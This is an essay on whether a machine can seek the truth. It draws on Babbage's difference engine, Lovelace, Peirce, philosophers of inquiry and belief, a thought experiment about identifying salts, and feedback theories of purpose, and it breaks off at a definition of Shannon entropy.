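# Can a Machine Seek the Truth?

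## What calculating engines do and what seeking seems to add

A difference engine is a mechanical calculator that works out the values of a formula by repeated addition and arranges them in a table. The English mathematician Charles Babbage began designing one in 1821, when people calculated the tables used by astronomers and navigators by hand. By the summer of 1822 he had a small working model. Such a machine can produce true statements for as long as someone keeps it moving, but hardly anyone would say that it is looking for the truth. It is harder to say exactly what the machine lacks, and philosophers, logicians and engineers have long disagreed about whether a more elaborate machine could have it. In a voiceover from the film *I, Robot* (2004), quoted on its IMDb page, a fictional roboticist asks, "When does a difference engine become the search for truth?"

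### The engine at work

*Babbage's Letter to Sir Humphry Davy* (1822) describes an early trial of a model of his calculating engine. The model made a table from the formula x² + x + 41 while a friend wrote down the numbers as they appeared. The friend kept slightly ahead at first, but once the numbers reached four figures, the machine was at least as fast. In another trial, the machine produced thirty numbers of the same table in two and a half minutes.

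The method needs only addition. For x = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the formula gives 41, 43, 47, 53 and 61. The differences between successive values, called first differences, are 2, 4, 6 and 8. The second difference, between successive first differences, is always 2, because going from x to x + 1 raises the value by 2x + 2, which grows by 2 at every step. So the operator sets 41, 2 and 2 on the wheels, and the machine repeats two additions. It adds the first difference to the value, then the second difference to the first difference. The first round gives a value of 43 and a first difference of 4, and the second round gives 47 and 6. A formula with x³ needs one more column of wheels, and each higher power needs another.

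| x | Value | First difference (to the next value) | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 43 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 47 | 6 | 2 |
| 3 | 53 | 8 | 2 |
| 4 | 61 | 10 | 2 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 39 | 1601 | 80 | 2 |
| 40 | 1681 | 82 | 2 |

This formula gives a prime number, one that only 1 and the number itself divide exactly, for every whole number x from 0 to 39. At x = 40 it gives 1681, which is 41 × 41. Babbage does not report taking the table that far, but the machine would have added 80 to 1601, shown 1681, and moved the first difference on to 82. None of its wheels has anything to do with primes, and this step is the same kind as all the ones before. Babbage's letter describes a table of primes up to ten million as a separate project, for which he had other principles in mind.

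### Producing truths, tracking them and seeking them

If the table is read as a list of primes, its first forty entries are correct and the next is wrong. The engine produces truths here only in the sense that some of its output is true. If the operator had set the first wheels to 42 instead of 41, every number in the table would have been even, and the engine would have run just as smoothly.

The same output deserves more credit as a table of the formula's values. If the engine starts with 17, 2 and 2, it tabulates x² + x + 17 instead. Its output varies reliably with the facts that the table reports, which is what truth-tracking means. A thermometer tracks the temperature in the same sense. Babbage took great trouble over this reliability, and he boasted that a later engine, which he designed in the 1840s, would "calculate rightly or not at all". Swade's *Automatic Computation* describes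 the wedges he designed for it. At set points in each cycle, a wedge enters between the teeth of every figure wheel and nudges a slightly displaced wheel back into place. If a wheel is out of place by more than two and a quarter degrees, the wedge hits a tooth and the whole engine jams.

The boast covers less than it seems to, because the engine only calculates correctly from the figures set on its wheels. Someone else has to determine whether those are the right figures. In his 1864 memoir, excerpted on WIST, an online collection of quotations, Babbage recalled that two members of Parliament had asked him whether the right answers would come out if someone put in the wrong figures. He said he could not understand the confusion behind the question.

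Truth-seeking means acting, and revising, in order to get a question right. Someone who wanted to know how long the run of primes lasts would test the values one by one, stop at 1681 and give up any hope that the run goes on for ever. The engine has no such hope, and one of Babbage's party tricks illustrates the difference. Bullock, in *Charles Babbage and the Emergence of Automated Reason*, recounts how Babbage would set part of his engine to count upwards by one rule and then switch to another at a point he had chosen beforehand. The integers might run in order to 100,000, for example, and then continue from 200,000. He wanted to make the theological point that an apparent miracle could follow from a law that never changed. The guests in his drawing room were surprised because they had expected a different number, while the engine was carrying out the step he had set, as it had every time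 before.

People can also calculate without seeking the answer, so the engine's lack of seeking may not be due to its being made of brass. The French government's great decimal tables, begun in the 1790s under Gaspard de Prony, relied for most of the labour on sixty to eighty people, few of whom, Babbage wrote, knew more than the first rules of arithmetic. They added and subtracted in a prescribed order and sent back the results. In this work they were doing what the engine does, and Babbage proposed to have the engine do it instead. They could no doubt look for things, and did so outside work, but nobody had asked them to look for logarithms.

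One addition to the engine brings it closer to looking for something. Babbage fitted his second machine with a bell to alert the operator when particular conditions arose in the column of results. Swade points out that if the bell can respond to a row of zeros, the engine can solve equations. For x² − 5x + 6 = 0, the left-hand side runs 6, 2, 0, 0, 2 as x goes from 0 to 4, so the bell rings at the two solutions, 2 and 3. If an equation has no solution, the operator can crank for ever. Unlike with the primes, an event in the machinery now depends on what the operator wants to know, and one may fairly call this a search. Yet the engine makes each turn just as it would if the answer had already been found, and it is the operator who stops and takes the count of turns as an answer.

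The same distinctions apply to questions about the world. Suppose a tube holds one of four salts and a machine must find out which. A machine that prints the same name every time will sometimes be right. If it has a sensor, and the name it prints changes with the salt, it tracks the truth. To seek the answer, it would presumably have to do more, such as choosing a second test because the first left two salts possible, or dropping its favoured answer when a result went against it.

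### The Analytical Engine, Lovelace and Peirce

A difference engine cannot choose anything, but from 1834 Babbage worked on a machine that could, within limits. The Analytical Engine, which he never built, was a design for a general-purpose computer. It had a store for numbers and a separate "mill" to operate on them, and it took its instructions from punched cards like those that controlled the patterns on a Jacquard loom. The English mathematician Ada Lovelace translated an Italian engineer's account of the design and added notes much longer than the account itself. In *Notes by the Translator* (1843), Lovelace explained that the Difference Engine can do nothing but add, and that even its starting numbers must come from calculations a human being has already done. The Analytical Engine needs only the order of operations and some numbers to work on.

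The Analytical Engine's next step could also depend on an intermediate result. Lovelace's main example computes the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence of fractions that appears in many areas of mathematics. At one point the engine performs a subtraction, then finishes if the result is zero and carries on if it isn't. She called this an "experimental operation". Division and a conditional step of this kind are enough to detect a value that isn't prime. Cards could direct the engine to divide each new value by every whole number from 2 up to its square root and to halt as soon as a division came out exactly, which would happen at 1681, on dividing by 41. So the complaint that nothing in the machine registers the end of the run of primes applies to the Difference Engine but not to the Analytical Engine.

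Lovelace had a different complaint. She wrote in Note G that the Analytical Engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything". It can do whatever people know how to order it to do, and it can follow an analysis, but it cannot anticipate any truth. Alan Turing disputed this in 1950. Lovelace did not mean that people would know the results in advance, since the purpose of such an engine is to produce results they don't have. She even allowed that someone could invent arbitrary laws and use the engine to get numbers nobody would otherwise have thought of, though she considered this little better than a philosophical amusement. Babbage took the idea seriously. Swade describes how the layout of the wheels suggested to him a new kind of series, with a clear rule for getting each term from the last but no known formula for the whole. Babbage then looked for the formula. Although the series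 came from the engine in a loose sense, it was Babbage who raised the question about it, and this seems to be the part of Lovelace's remark that is hardest to dispute.

By 1887, William Stanley Jevons and Allan Marquand had built logic machines that took in premises through a keyboard and displayed what followed. In *Logical Machines*, published that year, the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce thought the secret of these devices was very simple. If a machine is built so that event A forces event B, and B forces C, then A forces C, although nobody built a direct link from A to C. The machine has in effect carried out a syllogism. But in every machine, the relations between the parts produce further relations, so Peirce concluded that every machine is a reasoning machine, even a chemist's distilling flask.

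But Peirce also named two limits that apply to every machine. First, a machine has no initiative. It "cannot find its own problems", and it cannot choose between different procedures. For example, he could not see how a machine would find its way through the 70 or 80 simple steps needed to prove a certain theorem of geometry. He did not consider the lack of initiative a defect, since people want a machine to do their business and not its own. Second, a machine can do only what its maker designed it to do.

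Some of these claims no longer hold. Marquand's machine did have a fixed range, since it handled only four letters, but a general-purpose computer takes on a new task with each new program, as Lovelace had explained more than forty years earlier. Programs can now also steer through long proofs. Peirce anticipated this and argued that such a machine would still be doing only the special kind of thing its makers had planned for. The claim that the machine does not find its own problems still stands, though it is not obvious what would count as finding one.

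In *Reasoning and Instinct*, an undated manuscript, Peirce set a stricter test. He required a reasoner to be ready to re-examine its own method, but did not rule out a machine merely because it was not conscious. A machine that works on a fixed principle gives no assurance that the principle is sound, so people have to check it. Strictly speaking, he held, such a machine does not reason unless its maker has designed it to correct a defect in itself. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that every machine reasons. I would call the stricter test the more useful of the two if it were clearer about what counts as a "defect", since Babbage's wedges correct a displaced wheel but nothing in his engine corrects a badly chosen formula. Still, the test concerns how a machine is built, and Peirce did not claim that no machine could pass it. The economist Alfred Marshall had already imagined a candidate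 in the late 1860s. Bullock describes it as a logic machine that would make others like itself, with slight accidental variations, so that the better-suited ones lasted longer.

### What the symbols are about

Even if all this machinery works, something may still be missing, and the English logician John Venn came close to identifying it in 1880. He divided logical work into four steps: stating the facts in exact language, putting the statements into a form an engine can use, combining them, and interpreting the result. Venn thought an engine could help only with the combining. The other steps connect the symbols with what they are about, and we need some vocabulary for that connection to discuss the dispute over machines and truth.

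Computation transforms states or symbols according to rules, and one can describe it without saying what those states or symbols mean. In column addition, for example, "write down the 2 and carry the 1" is the same instruction whether the figures count apples or debts. Lovelace suggested that the engine might compose elaborate pieces of music if someone could express the relations between musical notes in a suitable form. The engine would work the same way on harmony as on the motions of the moon.

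Intentionality is the property of being about something. The belief that it is raining has this property because it is about the weather, but a raindrop does not. Intentionality has little to do with doing things on purpose. A daydream can be about the sea even if the person having it did not choose to.

A shopping list is also about milk, but only because people read and write those marks in a certain way. Philosophers call this derived intentionality because the marks get their aboutness from the people who use them. The shopper's thought that the milk has run out seems to have original intentionality, which means its aboutness does not come from an interpreter or user. The content of a state or symbol is what it represents, and content can be correct or incorrect. A road sign that gives the distance to Oxford as 12 miles is wrong if the distance is 15, and a sign in French with the same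 content is wrong in the same way.

Even if the salt machine prints the right name after a sensible series of tests, a critic may deny that it sought the answer. The critic may mean that the machine's states mean nothing to it, and that the printed name is about a salt only for the chemist who reads it. John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment is the best-known argument for this view. Another critic could accept that the machine's states have meaning for it but say that the aim is the chemist's, because she was the one who wanted to know. A third could doubt that truth guides the machine. It might choose tests that look thorough and print names that sound likely, and be right most of the time, even though its answers depend little on what is in the tube. One of these objections may hold even if another fails. For example, a chemist who works for a client gets her question from someone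 else, but she may still care only about what is in the tube.

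## What it takes to inquire

Plato's dialogue *Meno* contains an argument that nobody can seek the truth. Socrates and Meno have failed to say what virtue is, and when Socrates proposes that they keep looking, Meno asks how anyone can look for a thing without knowing what it is. Even if Socrates came across it by luck, Meno asks, "how will you know that it's the unknown thing you're looking for?", in the translation quoted in Epoché Magazine's *Merleau-Ponty, Education and the Meno Paradox*. According to the argument, people can't find an answer they already know, or recognise one they don't. *Meno's Paradox*, a short summary on Fordham University's website, illustrates the problem of recognition with someone who has no idea what a chiliagon is, and so cannot tell whether it has 1,000 angles or 1,001.

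Socrates replies that the soul has already learned everything and that what people call learning is recollection, according to notes on the dialogue from MIT OpenCourseWare. He also gives a demonstration, which has held up better than the doctrine. He asks an enslaved boy who has never studied geometry to find a square with twice the area of a given one. The given square has sides of two feet and an area of four square feet, so the boy needs an area of eight. He tries doubling the side, which gives sixteen, and then a side of three feet, which gives nine. With a good deal of prompting, he arrives at the square built on the diagonal. The boy does not know the answer at the start, but he understands the question well enough to see that sixteen and nine are wrong.

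The usual way out of the puzzle is to say that a person can grasp a question without having its answer. In *Why Suspend Judging?*, Jane Friedman (2017) follows a standard idea in linguistics and pairs each question with the set of its possible answers. The question whether Rover broke the vase has two possible answers, and the question who broke it has one for each suspect. Someone who grasps the question knows roughly what belongs in the set, but not which member is true. A person who has never met the word "chiliagon" lacks even this rough knowledge, so Meno is right about her, though she can still ask what the word means.

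### Having a question open

Friedman starts from the inquirer's state of mind. A detective and a refuse collector might pick up the same items at a crime scene, but only the detective is inquiring into who committed the crime, because only she is trying to find out. Wondering, curiosity and deliberation are states of this sort, and Friedman points out that they are directed at questions. People wonder whether it will rain, or why the grass is green. They can believe or know that it will rain, but they can't wonder *that* it will. When someone is in such a state, the question is on what Friedman calls the person's research agenda. The person need not be working on it at the moment, but will tend to notice information that bears on it.

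Inquiring into a question takes more than lacking an answer to it. A rock has no belief about who broke the vase, but the question is not open for the rock. Friedman argues that an inquirer suspends judgment, which she takes to be a neutral attitude and not merely the absence of belief. She also proposes the Ignorance Norm, under which a person who knows the answer to a question ought not to be inquiring into it. People often break this norm. Someone may spend twenty minutes wondering where her keys are when, in a sense, she knew all along that she had put them in her tennis bag. Friedman claims only that something has gone wrong in such a case. In *Wondering about What You Know*, Archer rejects the norm, arguing that wondering has functions besides taking people from ignorance to knowledge. Double-checking is a hard case for Friedman, since careful people deliberately check answers they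 already know. She replies that double-checking can be reasonable overall and still be improper in one respect.

*Intentions and Inquiry* (2025), by Daniel Friedman, holds that an inquirer needs an intention to answer the question, rather than curiosity or wonder. On that view, a bored tax inspector can inquire as fully as a fascinated astronomer. Inquiry then seems less like a feeling than a commitment that shapes what someone does next, so a machine without feelings would face one fewer obstacle to inquiring.

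### Which acts belong to an inquiry

*The Interrogative Structure of Inquiry* (Friedman 2026, draft) turns from the state of mind to the action. Friedman imagines wanting to know whether a book is in the library on a freezing day when her internet is down. She puts on her winter clothes, packs her library card, walks over and searches the shelves. All of these acts serve the inquiry, but they play different roles, which Friedman distinguishes with a "by"-test. It sounds wrong to say that she investigated whether the book was there by putting on her gloves, but fine to say that she investigated it by searching the shelves. If she had reached the library and then sat in the lobby until closing time, she would have prepared for an inquiry but not carried it out.

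Asking the librarian instead would have played the same part as the search. Friedman concludes that both acts are ways of asking the question, one of a person and the other of the world. So an inquiry succeeds only if the answer comes from something the inquirer did to get it. Suppose she is curious about who is coming to dinner, makes a half-hearted effort to find out, and then picks up a slip of paper that turns out to be the guest list. She has her answer, but her inquiry did not succeed. Asking the world doesn't always require moving around, though. Someone who sits on a park bench counting the orange cars that go by never gets up, but she has to keep looking for them.

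The test relies on a sense of what sounds right in English, and it does not explain why an inquirer would search some shelves and not others. Siegel (2024), in *How do lines of inquiry unfold?*, comes closer to explaining this. She proposes that inquirers extend an inquiry by treating further facts and questions as things a reasonable answer depends on. A voter who wonders whether the president should run for re-election may ask how old he is, then decide that his age hardly matters and ask what he could still accomplish. The voter has then changed what she will count as evidence. Siegel distinguishes such questions from merely procedural ones. If someone wants to know which of two missing bags holds her chewing gum, finding the bags would let her look, but their location is not evidence of which one holds the gum.

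In *Inquiry for the Mistaken and Confused*, Arianna Falbo proposes that it is impermissible to inquire into a question when it is rational to be sure that doing so will bring no improvement. Under this norm, a baker who wants the exact weight of the first loaf ever made, and knows that no record of it exists, should stop asking archaeologists about it. A patient with no medical training who has stared at her own brain scans for hours should also stop. The norm depends on what it is rational to be sure of, so hoping for an answer does not make it permissible for the baker to continue.

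Falbo's rivals require more of an inquirer. Christopher Willard-Kyle holds that she must know that her question has a true answer, even though she does not know what it is. Falbo replies with a tourist who asks a stranger for the local coffee shop in a town that has banned coffee. Her question has no true answer, but asking it rids her of a false belief. Johann Joachim Becher, who proposed the phlogiston theory in 1667, could reasonably have asked why burning things give off phlogiston, although phlogiston does not exist. These cases seem decisive against Willard-Kyle's rule, at least for beginners and for people working at the edge of a science. They also make the usual answer to Meno less strict, because they show that a seeker can be partly mistaken about her own question.

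### What inquirers are after

Philosophers disagree about what an inquiry must achieve. In "The Fixation of Belief" (1877), Peirce described doubt as an irritation and inquiry as the struggle to escape it. He held that the sole object of inquiry is to settle opinion. People imagine that they want a true opinion, but a firm belief satisfies them whether it is true or not, and since everyone thinks her own beliefs true, adding "true" doesn't change the aim. Peirce thought that some ways of settling opinion fail. People who cling to an opinion, for example by avoiding newspapers that disagree, keep meeting others who think differently. No authority can regulate every opinion, and what seems agreeable to reason changes like a fashion. He recommended the method of science because he thought opinion stays settled only when something outside our thinking fixes it.

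The argument gives inquirers a reason to care about truth only as a means of staying settled. Suppose a parent looking for a lost child could end the irritation for good by taking a pill that produces an untroubled belief that the child is safe. Hardly any parent would take it, and the natural explanation is that the parent wants to be right about where the child is.

Taking true belief as the aim of inquiry rules out the pill but still allows a lucky guess. A detective who names the culprit by tossing a coin may end up with a true belief, but we would not say that she had solved the case. Partly for this reason, many philosophers say that inquiry aims at knowledge. Christoph Kelp, whose view Falbo describes in the survey *The Zetetic*, compares inquiry to chess. He thinks knowledge is the aim that makes inquiry what it is, just as checkmate is the aim that makes chess the game it is.

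On the knowledge view, someone who knows the answer has reached the goal of inquiry, so it seems she ought to decline further evidence, which could only mislead her. Brown presses this difficulty in *Knowledge, inquiry and dogmatism* and finds a range of replies unconvincing. Beddor (2024) argues in *Inquiry beyond knowledge* that knowledge does not require absolute certainty, and that this fits badly with making knowledge the goal. He proposes that inquirers aim at the best possible credences, or degrees of confidence. Others propose understanding as the goal. Someone who has it on good authority that metal fatigue brought down a bridge knows why it fell, but may still want to understand how a small crack could do that. Falbo's view allows for all of these goals, because she thinks inquiry can aim at any improvement in one's position on the question, including greater confidence or the discovery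 of a mistake. Friedman, in her 2026 draft, doubts that inquirers share any aim of acquiring something, since some of them seem to be exploring. She thinks they share the activity of asking questions.

The dispute over the goal of inquiry may matter less than it seems for a machine that has to give an answer. All the philosophers who name a goal, except Peirce, agree that a confident mistake does not achieve it. They disagree about how much more than a correct answer an inquirer needs. Beddor's degrees of confidence are the easiest goal to build into a machine because they are numbers.

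### Belief and the truth

Inquiry usually ends in a belief. In *Deciding to Believe* (1970), Bernard Williams used the slogan that belief aims at truth to explain why people cannot believe things at will. He meant partly that to believe something is to take it to be true, and that a belief can be criticized as false. David Hume had treated the inability to believe at will as simply a fact about human beings. According to Cook's summary in *Deciding to Believe Without Self-Deception*, Williams thought it followed from what belief is. If a person could produce a belief just by willing it, she would know that she could do so whether or not it was true, so she could hardly regard the result as something she took to be true.

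Williams also imagined a machine that gathered information about its surroundings and printed it out. It would have states that represented the world, depended on what it had taken in, and might be wrong. He would call these states something like beliefs, but not beliefs, because they lead straight to a print-out. A person can keep her belief to herself or assert the opposite, so what she says depends on her will as well as her beliefs. But an engineer could add a stage that sometimes withheld or altered the print-out, and the question would then be whether that stage amounted to a will. It is also unclear why finding out what is in a tube should require the ability to lie about it.

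Later philosophers have taken the slogan in two ways. David Velleman reads it as a statement of purpose. Imagining that it is raining, assuming it for the sake of argument and believing it all involve treating it as true. He holds that a believer treats it as true in order to get the truth right, though this purpose may belong to her cognitive systems and not to any intention of hers. Asbjørn Steglich-Petersen attributes the purpose to the person forming the belief. His *An Instrumentalist Unification of Zetetic and Epistemic Reasons* treats inquiry as directed at an aim too, so that anyone with a reason to figure something out has a reason to take the means to do so.

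Ralph Wedgwood and Nishi Shah read the slogan that belief aims at truth as a norm, on which a belief is correct if and only if it is true. Shah's main evidence is that when someone asks herself whether to believe that it is raining, she immediately turns to whether it is raining. She does not consider a prize for believing it, though the prize would be a good reason to pretend. If truth were merely one of her purposes, the prize should at least compete with it. Velleman could defend the purpose view by replying that this purpose is very strong, but then he has trouble with wishful thinking, which produces real beliefs that seem only weakly governed by truth. Shah explains the difference by saying that a person who deliberates about what to believe uses the concept of belief, which includes the standard of truth, while wishful thinkers do not deliberate.

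The choice between Velleman's and Shah's readings affects what a machine would need in order to seek the truth. On Velleman's reading, a system's states could aim at truth without the system having any grasp of truth, provided something in it regulates those states to fit the facts. On Shah's, deliberating about what to believe requires a thinker who applies a standard to herself.

Donald Davidson set a stricter condition. In "Thought and Talk" (1975) and "Rational Animals" (1982), he argued that nobody can have beliefs without the concept of belief, and with it the idea of a truth that does not depend on what anyone thinks. He supported this with an example of surprise, in which someone believes there is a coin in her pocket, empties the pocket and finds nothing. To be surprised, and not just startled, she has to notice the contrast between what she believed and how things are. Davidson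 thought that only creatures who interpret one another's speech could have the idea of such a contrast, so he denied that animals without language have beliefs.

Babies and animals still seem to find things out. Friedman (2020), in *The Epistemic and the Zetetic*, assumes that animals inquire, and experiments with infants give the assumption some support. Aimee Stahl and Lisa Feigenson reported in 2015 that eleven-month-olds who had seen an object apparently pass through a solid wall tended to bang it afterwards, while those who had seen it apparently stay up without support tended to drop it. The babies seem to have been testing whichever expectation the object had violated. Davidson could answer that they only behave *as if* they had beliefs, and no experiment of this kind would force him to give that up. But if he is right, a creature can run a well-chosen test without having beliefs in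 his sense. It therefore seems safer to require that a mismatch with the facts can change a seeker's answer than to require that the seeker have a concept of truth.

### Four salts in a tube

Suppose a chemist gives a machine a tube of white powder that could be sodium chloride, potassium chloride, sodium carbonate or potassium carbonate. The machine can hold a sample in a flame, add dilute acid to it, or stir it into water.

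| Salt | Flame | Dilute acid | Water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sodium chloride | Yellow | No fizz | Dissolves |
| Potassium chloride | Lilac | No fizz | Dissolves |
| Sodium carbonate | Yellow | Fizzes | Dissolves |
| Potassium carbonate | Lilac | Fizzes | Dissolves |

The flame test and the acid test each narrow the possibilities to two salts, and together they narrow them to one. Testing with water doesn't help tell the salts apart. A trace of sodium gives a yellow flame strong enough to hide potassium's lilac, so a slightly impure potassium salt may be mistaken for a sodium salt. A chemist who suspects this looks at the flame through blue cobalt glass, which absorbs the yellow and lets the lilac through.

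The accounts of inquiry and belief suggest six candidate requirements for seeking the answer. Few philosophers would insist on all of them.

1. The machine has states about the world. Some state of it must stand for what is in the tube and be capable of being wrong. If that state has only derived intentionality, there is nothing for the machine itself to get right.

2. The question is open for the machine. One that had "potassium chloride" fixed in advance could go through every test as a show. A blank memory would not do either, for the same reason that a rock does not suspend judgment. Something in the machine has to keep the four possibilities in play and treat none of them as settled.

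3. Evidence can overturn its answer. A yellow flame and no fizz point to sodium chloride. If the blue glass then shows lilac, the answer should change to potassium chloride. A machine that would print "sodium chloride" regardless has stopped asking.

4. It chooses acts because they bear on the question. After a yellow flame, the acid separates the two salts that remain, while the water would separate nothing. A machine that follows a fixed routine of flame and then acid will name a clean sample correctly every time, so a string of right answers does not show that it chose anything. It would be more telling to take away the acid and see whether the machine turns to some other test that divides the chlorides from the carbonates. There are ways of calculating which test to run, and they belong to the view of seeking as a kind of control.

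5. It stops because the question is answered. Babbage's engine could ring a bell at a solution, but the operator did the stopping. A machine that halts after two tests because two is its limit has much the same defect, and it will halt just as promptly when the flame was doubtful. Falbo's norm adds a second good reason to stop, which is that nothing more can help. With no acid and no substitute, the machine should report that two salts are still possible.

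6. The aim is the machine's own, and not only the chemist's. That she supplied the question does not settle the matter, since people take on other people's questions too. Some philosophers would say that those people care about the answer and the machine does not.

An engineer can dirty the sample or hide a reagent to check whether the machine can revise its conclusions, choose tests and determine when to stop. It is much less clear what trial would show that the machine's states are about salts, or that the aim is its own. Most of the philosophical argument over machines has been about those two questions.

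None of the six is a love of truth in general. Friedman (2020) shows that answering one question can conflict with learning other truths, using the example of an inquirer who wants to know how many windows the Chrysler Building has. She stands outside Grand Central Station and counts for an hour. Meanwhile, she could be learning other things from the street around her or by drawing conclusions from what she already knows, but she has to ignore nearly all of it or lose count. Friedman finds this troubling for the theory of knowledge, in which it is normally fine to believe whatever one has excellent evidence for. But it helps the case for the salt machine, because a device could seek the truth about one tube of powder without seeking any other truth. A machine built to collect as many truths as possible might never open the tube, since it could collect more by tabulating x² + x + 41.

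## The view that seeking is a kind of control

One view explains how a machine could have an aim by treating seeking as a kind of correction. On this view, something seeks a goal if it keeps acting to close the gap between its present state and the goal, and changes what it does when that fails. Machines have long done this, so anyone who accepts the view has little reason to doubt that a machine can seek a goal.

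In a toilet tank, for example, the float sinks with the water after a flush and opens a valve. Water runs in, the float rises, and the valve closes. If only half the water has escaped, the tank replaces only that half. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a chapter of *The Things We Do*, traces the idea to Ktesibios, a barber and mechanic in Alexandria in the third century BC, who needed a constant level of water to drive a clock. James Watt's governor of 1788 does the same for the speed of a steam engine. Two spinning balls swing outwards as the engine speeds up, which reduces the flow of steam. Engineers call this negative feedback, because the device's effects return to it and oppose whatever disturbs it.

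### Purpose as the correction of error

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), by the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow, proposed explaining purpose in animals and some machines in terms of feedback. Wiener and Bigelow had worked on feedback systems for aiming anti-aircraft guns. The three considered only how an object and its surroundings affect each other, not what the object is made of. They called behaviour active if the object itself supplies the energy for it, and called active behaviour purposeful if it can be interpreted as directed at a goal. They defined a goal as a final condition in which the object has a definite relation to another object or event.

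They admitted that "can interpret" is vague, but they thought everyone knows purpose from their own experience. Someone who decides to drink from a glass chooses that result, and the movements follow without her choosing which muscles to contract or in what order.

They held that only some machines are purposeful. A clock serves its owner's purposes and moves in an orderly way, but it isn't moving towards any final condition. When the hands reach noon, they carry on. A gun can help someone hit a target, but it works just as well when she fires at random, so reaching a goal is not part of what the gun itself does. By the same standard, Babbage's difference engine is not purposeful either. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism is purposeful, because its distance from the goal, or "margin of error", controls what it does next. When the target ship turns, the torpedo turns after it.

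Some purposeful behaviour is too fast to correct. A snake's strike at a frog is over before a nerve signal could travel from the snake's eye to its brain and on to its muscles, so the snake needs information about the frog before the strike but uses none during it. Rosenblueth and colleagues reserved "teleological" for behaviour that is corrected by signals from the goal while it is under way. They also distinguished following from predicting. An amoeba moves towards whatever it is reacting to, while a cat runs towards where the mouse will be. Throwing a stone at a moving target requires predicting the paths of both the target and the stone.

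Rosenblueth and colleagues' best evidence that animals and machines share a mechanism was that both can fail in the same way. If a light-seeking machine corrects too strongly, it overshoots, overcorrects again, and swings more and more widely until it misses. People with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain at the back of the head, may look quite normal at rest, but when they lift a glass of water to drink, the hand swings more and more widely as the glass nears the mouth, and the water spills. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggested that the cerebellum's main job is to control this feedback. The similarity between the failures does not prove that the working systems are alike, but it is stronger evidence than the fact that cats and torpedoes both chase things.

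The proposal also removed an old objection to explaining anything by its purpose, which is that a future goal cannot cause anything now. The torpedo turns because of a signal reaching it now, and it can be fully deterministic and still differ from a clock.

### Too many goals, and goals that do not exist

In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, the philosopher Richard Taylor (1950) objected first to the proposal's definitions. The 1943 paper counts any change in an object relative to its surroundings as behaviour. Taylor pointed out that a still object then "behaves" whenever things move around it, as a lamp post does when traffic passes. His example of a compass needle was a stronger objection. If someone pushes the needle aside, it swings back to north, much as the torpedo swings back towards the ship. Rosenblueth and Wiener replied the same year. Ernst von Glasersfeld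 (1990), in *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation*, quotes them as calling the needle's behaviour passive but agreeing that it seemed desirable to regard it as purposeful.

They may have conceded more than necessary. The 1943 rule counted only active behaviour as purposeful, which would have excluded the needle, since the magnetic field moves it. But that stricter rule would not have solved the problem either. A candle flame is active, because it burns its own wax, and it stands up again after a draught, yet hardly anyone thinks that standing upright is its goal.

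Later philosophers tried to say what the needle lacks. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, summarises their two usual tests. A system is plastic if it reaches the same outcome from different starting points or by different routes, and persistent if it corrects for disturbances along the way. A hunting falcon passes both tests, but so does a marble in a bowl, which rolls back to the bottom from any side, however often someone nudges it. The wedges that straighten the figure wheels in Babbage's engine would also do fairly well on both tests.

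In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau examines several attempts to exclude the marble from goal-directed systems. Ernest Nagel suggested that at least two independent variables must govern a goal-directed system. Bedau answers with a pendulum that hangs from a rubber band, whose length changes with the temperature. If the rule requires two independent forces that bring the system back, a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath meets it. If those forces must also be coordinated, the rule excludes the kidneys and muscles, which together keep a mammal's blood at about 90% water and are the kind of system the rule was meant to include. Bedau concludes that no purely descriptive condition will work, because having a goal involves some kind of value. The candle and the marble seem to show that a system can return to a state without seeking it, but they do not show that the torpedo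 has no goal, since it could have one for some further reason.

Taylor's other main objection was that people can seek things that do not exist. Alchemists spent centuries looking for the philosopher's stone, although there was no stone to send signals that could correct their course. Failure causes a related difficulty even when the goal is real. Tugby takes an example from the philosopher Israel Scheffler, in which a cat crouches in front of a mousehole and nothing comes out. The crouching alone does not show that the cat is after a mouse and not, say, a bird. The natural reply is that the cat would have chased a mouse if one had appeared, but it would probably have chased a bird too. Tugby argues that the obvious ways of making this reply exact either meet counterexamples or become empty.

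In their reply, Rosenblueth and Wiener imagined a car that follows a man along a road to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to our analysis of the car's behaviour if sense organs and mechanical controls guided it instead of a human driver. They also observed, as Tugby reports, that someone could design a weapon that, against her intentions, is organised to kill innocent people. If so, a machine's goal depends on how it works and may differ from what its designer intended. For a salt machine this would be a step towards an aim of its own, although a faulty aim could count as its own just as easily as a good one.

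In his rejoinder, also from 1950, Taylor conceded that he had offered no account of purpose, and he supplied one. An agent acts on purpose when it desires something and does what it believes will bring that thing about. Neither has to be conscious. If a chair collapses under a man, we can say he believed it would hold him, even if he had never thought about it. The alchemists are no problem for this account, because people can desire and believe in things that do not exist. But it leaves open whether a machine could have desires and beliefs.

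William Powers, who applied control theory to psychology, gave the feedback theorist a better answer in 1973. As von Glasersfeld explains it, the goal of a feedback system is a reference inside the system, with which it compares what it senses, rather than an object in the world. Suppose a thermostat is set to 20 degrees in a house with broken windows, where the temperature never gets above 15. There is no room at 20 degrees to send a signal, but the heating stays on because the reading is below the setting. This also helps with the objection that the definition fits too much, since a compass needle has no such setting. The help is limited, though, because the "reference" in the toilet tank is only the position of the float on its arm, and someone could say that the shape of the bowl fixes the marble's resting place in much the same way.

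For the alchemists, the reference had to be a state that was about the philosopher's stone, not a dial setting, and no actual stone ever met the standard it set. So a feedback theorist can explain the search for things that do not exist only by giving the seeker a state with content. The user sets the reference in thermostats, automatic pilots and torpedoes, as von Glasersfeld notes, whereas people often set their own. The philosopher Hans Jonas went further and complained that nothing matters to a feedback machine, whoever sets its reference.

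### From hitting a target to reducing uncertainty

A torpedo can detect a ship before reaching it, but a machine trying to identify the salt in a tube cannot measure how far its current guess is from the right answer, because it would need to know the answer already. Meno would have concluded that the machine cannot search for the answer at all. But the machine can measure its own uncertainty without knowing the answer, and choose actions that are likely to reduce it.

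Entropy, as Claude Shannon defined it in 1948, is a measure of uncertainty in bits. To calculate it, multiply each possibility's probability by the base-2 logarithm of that probability, add up the results and reverse the sign:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

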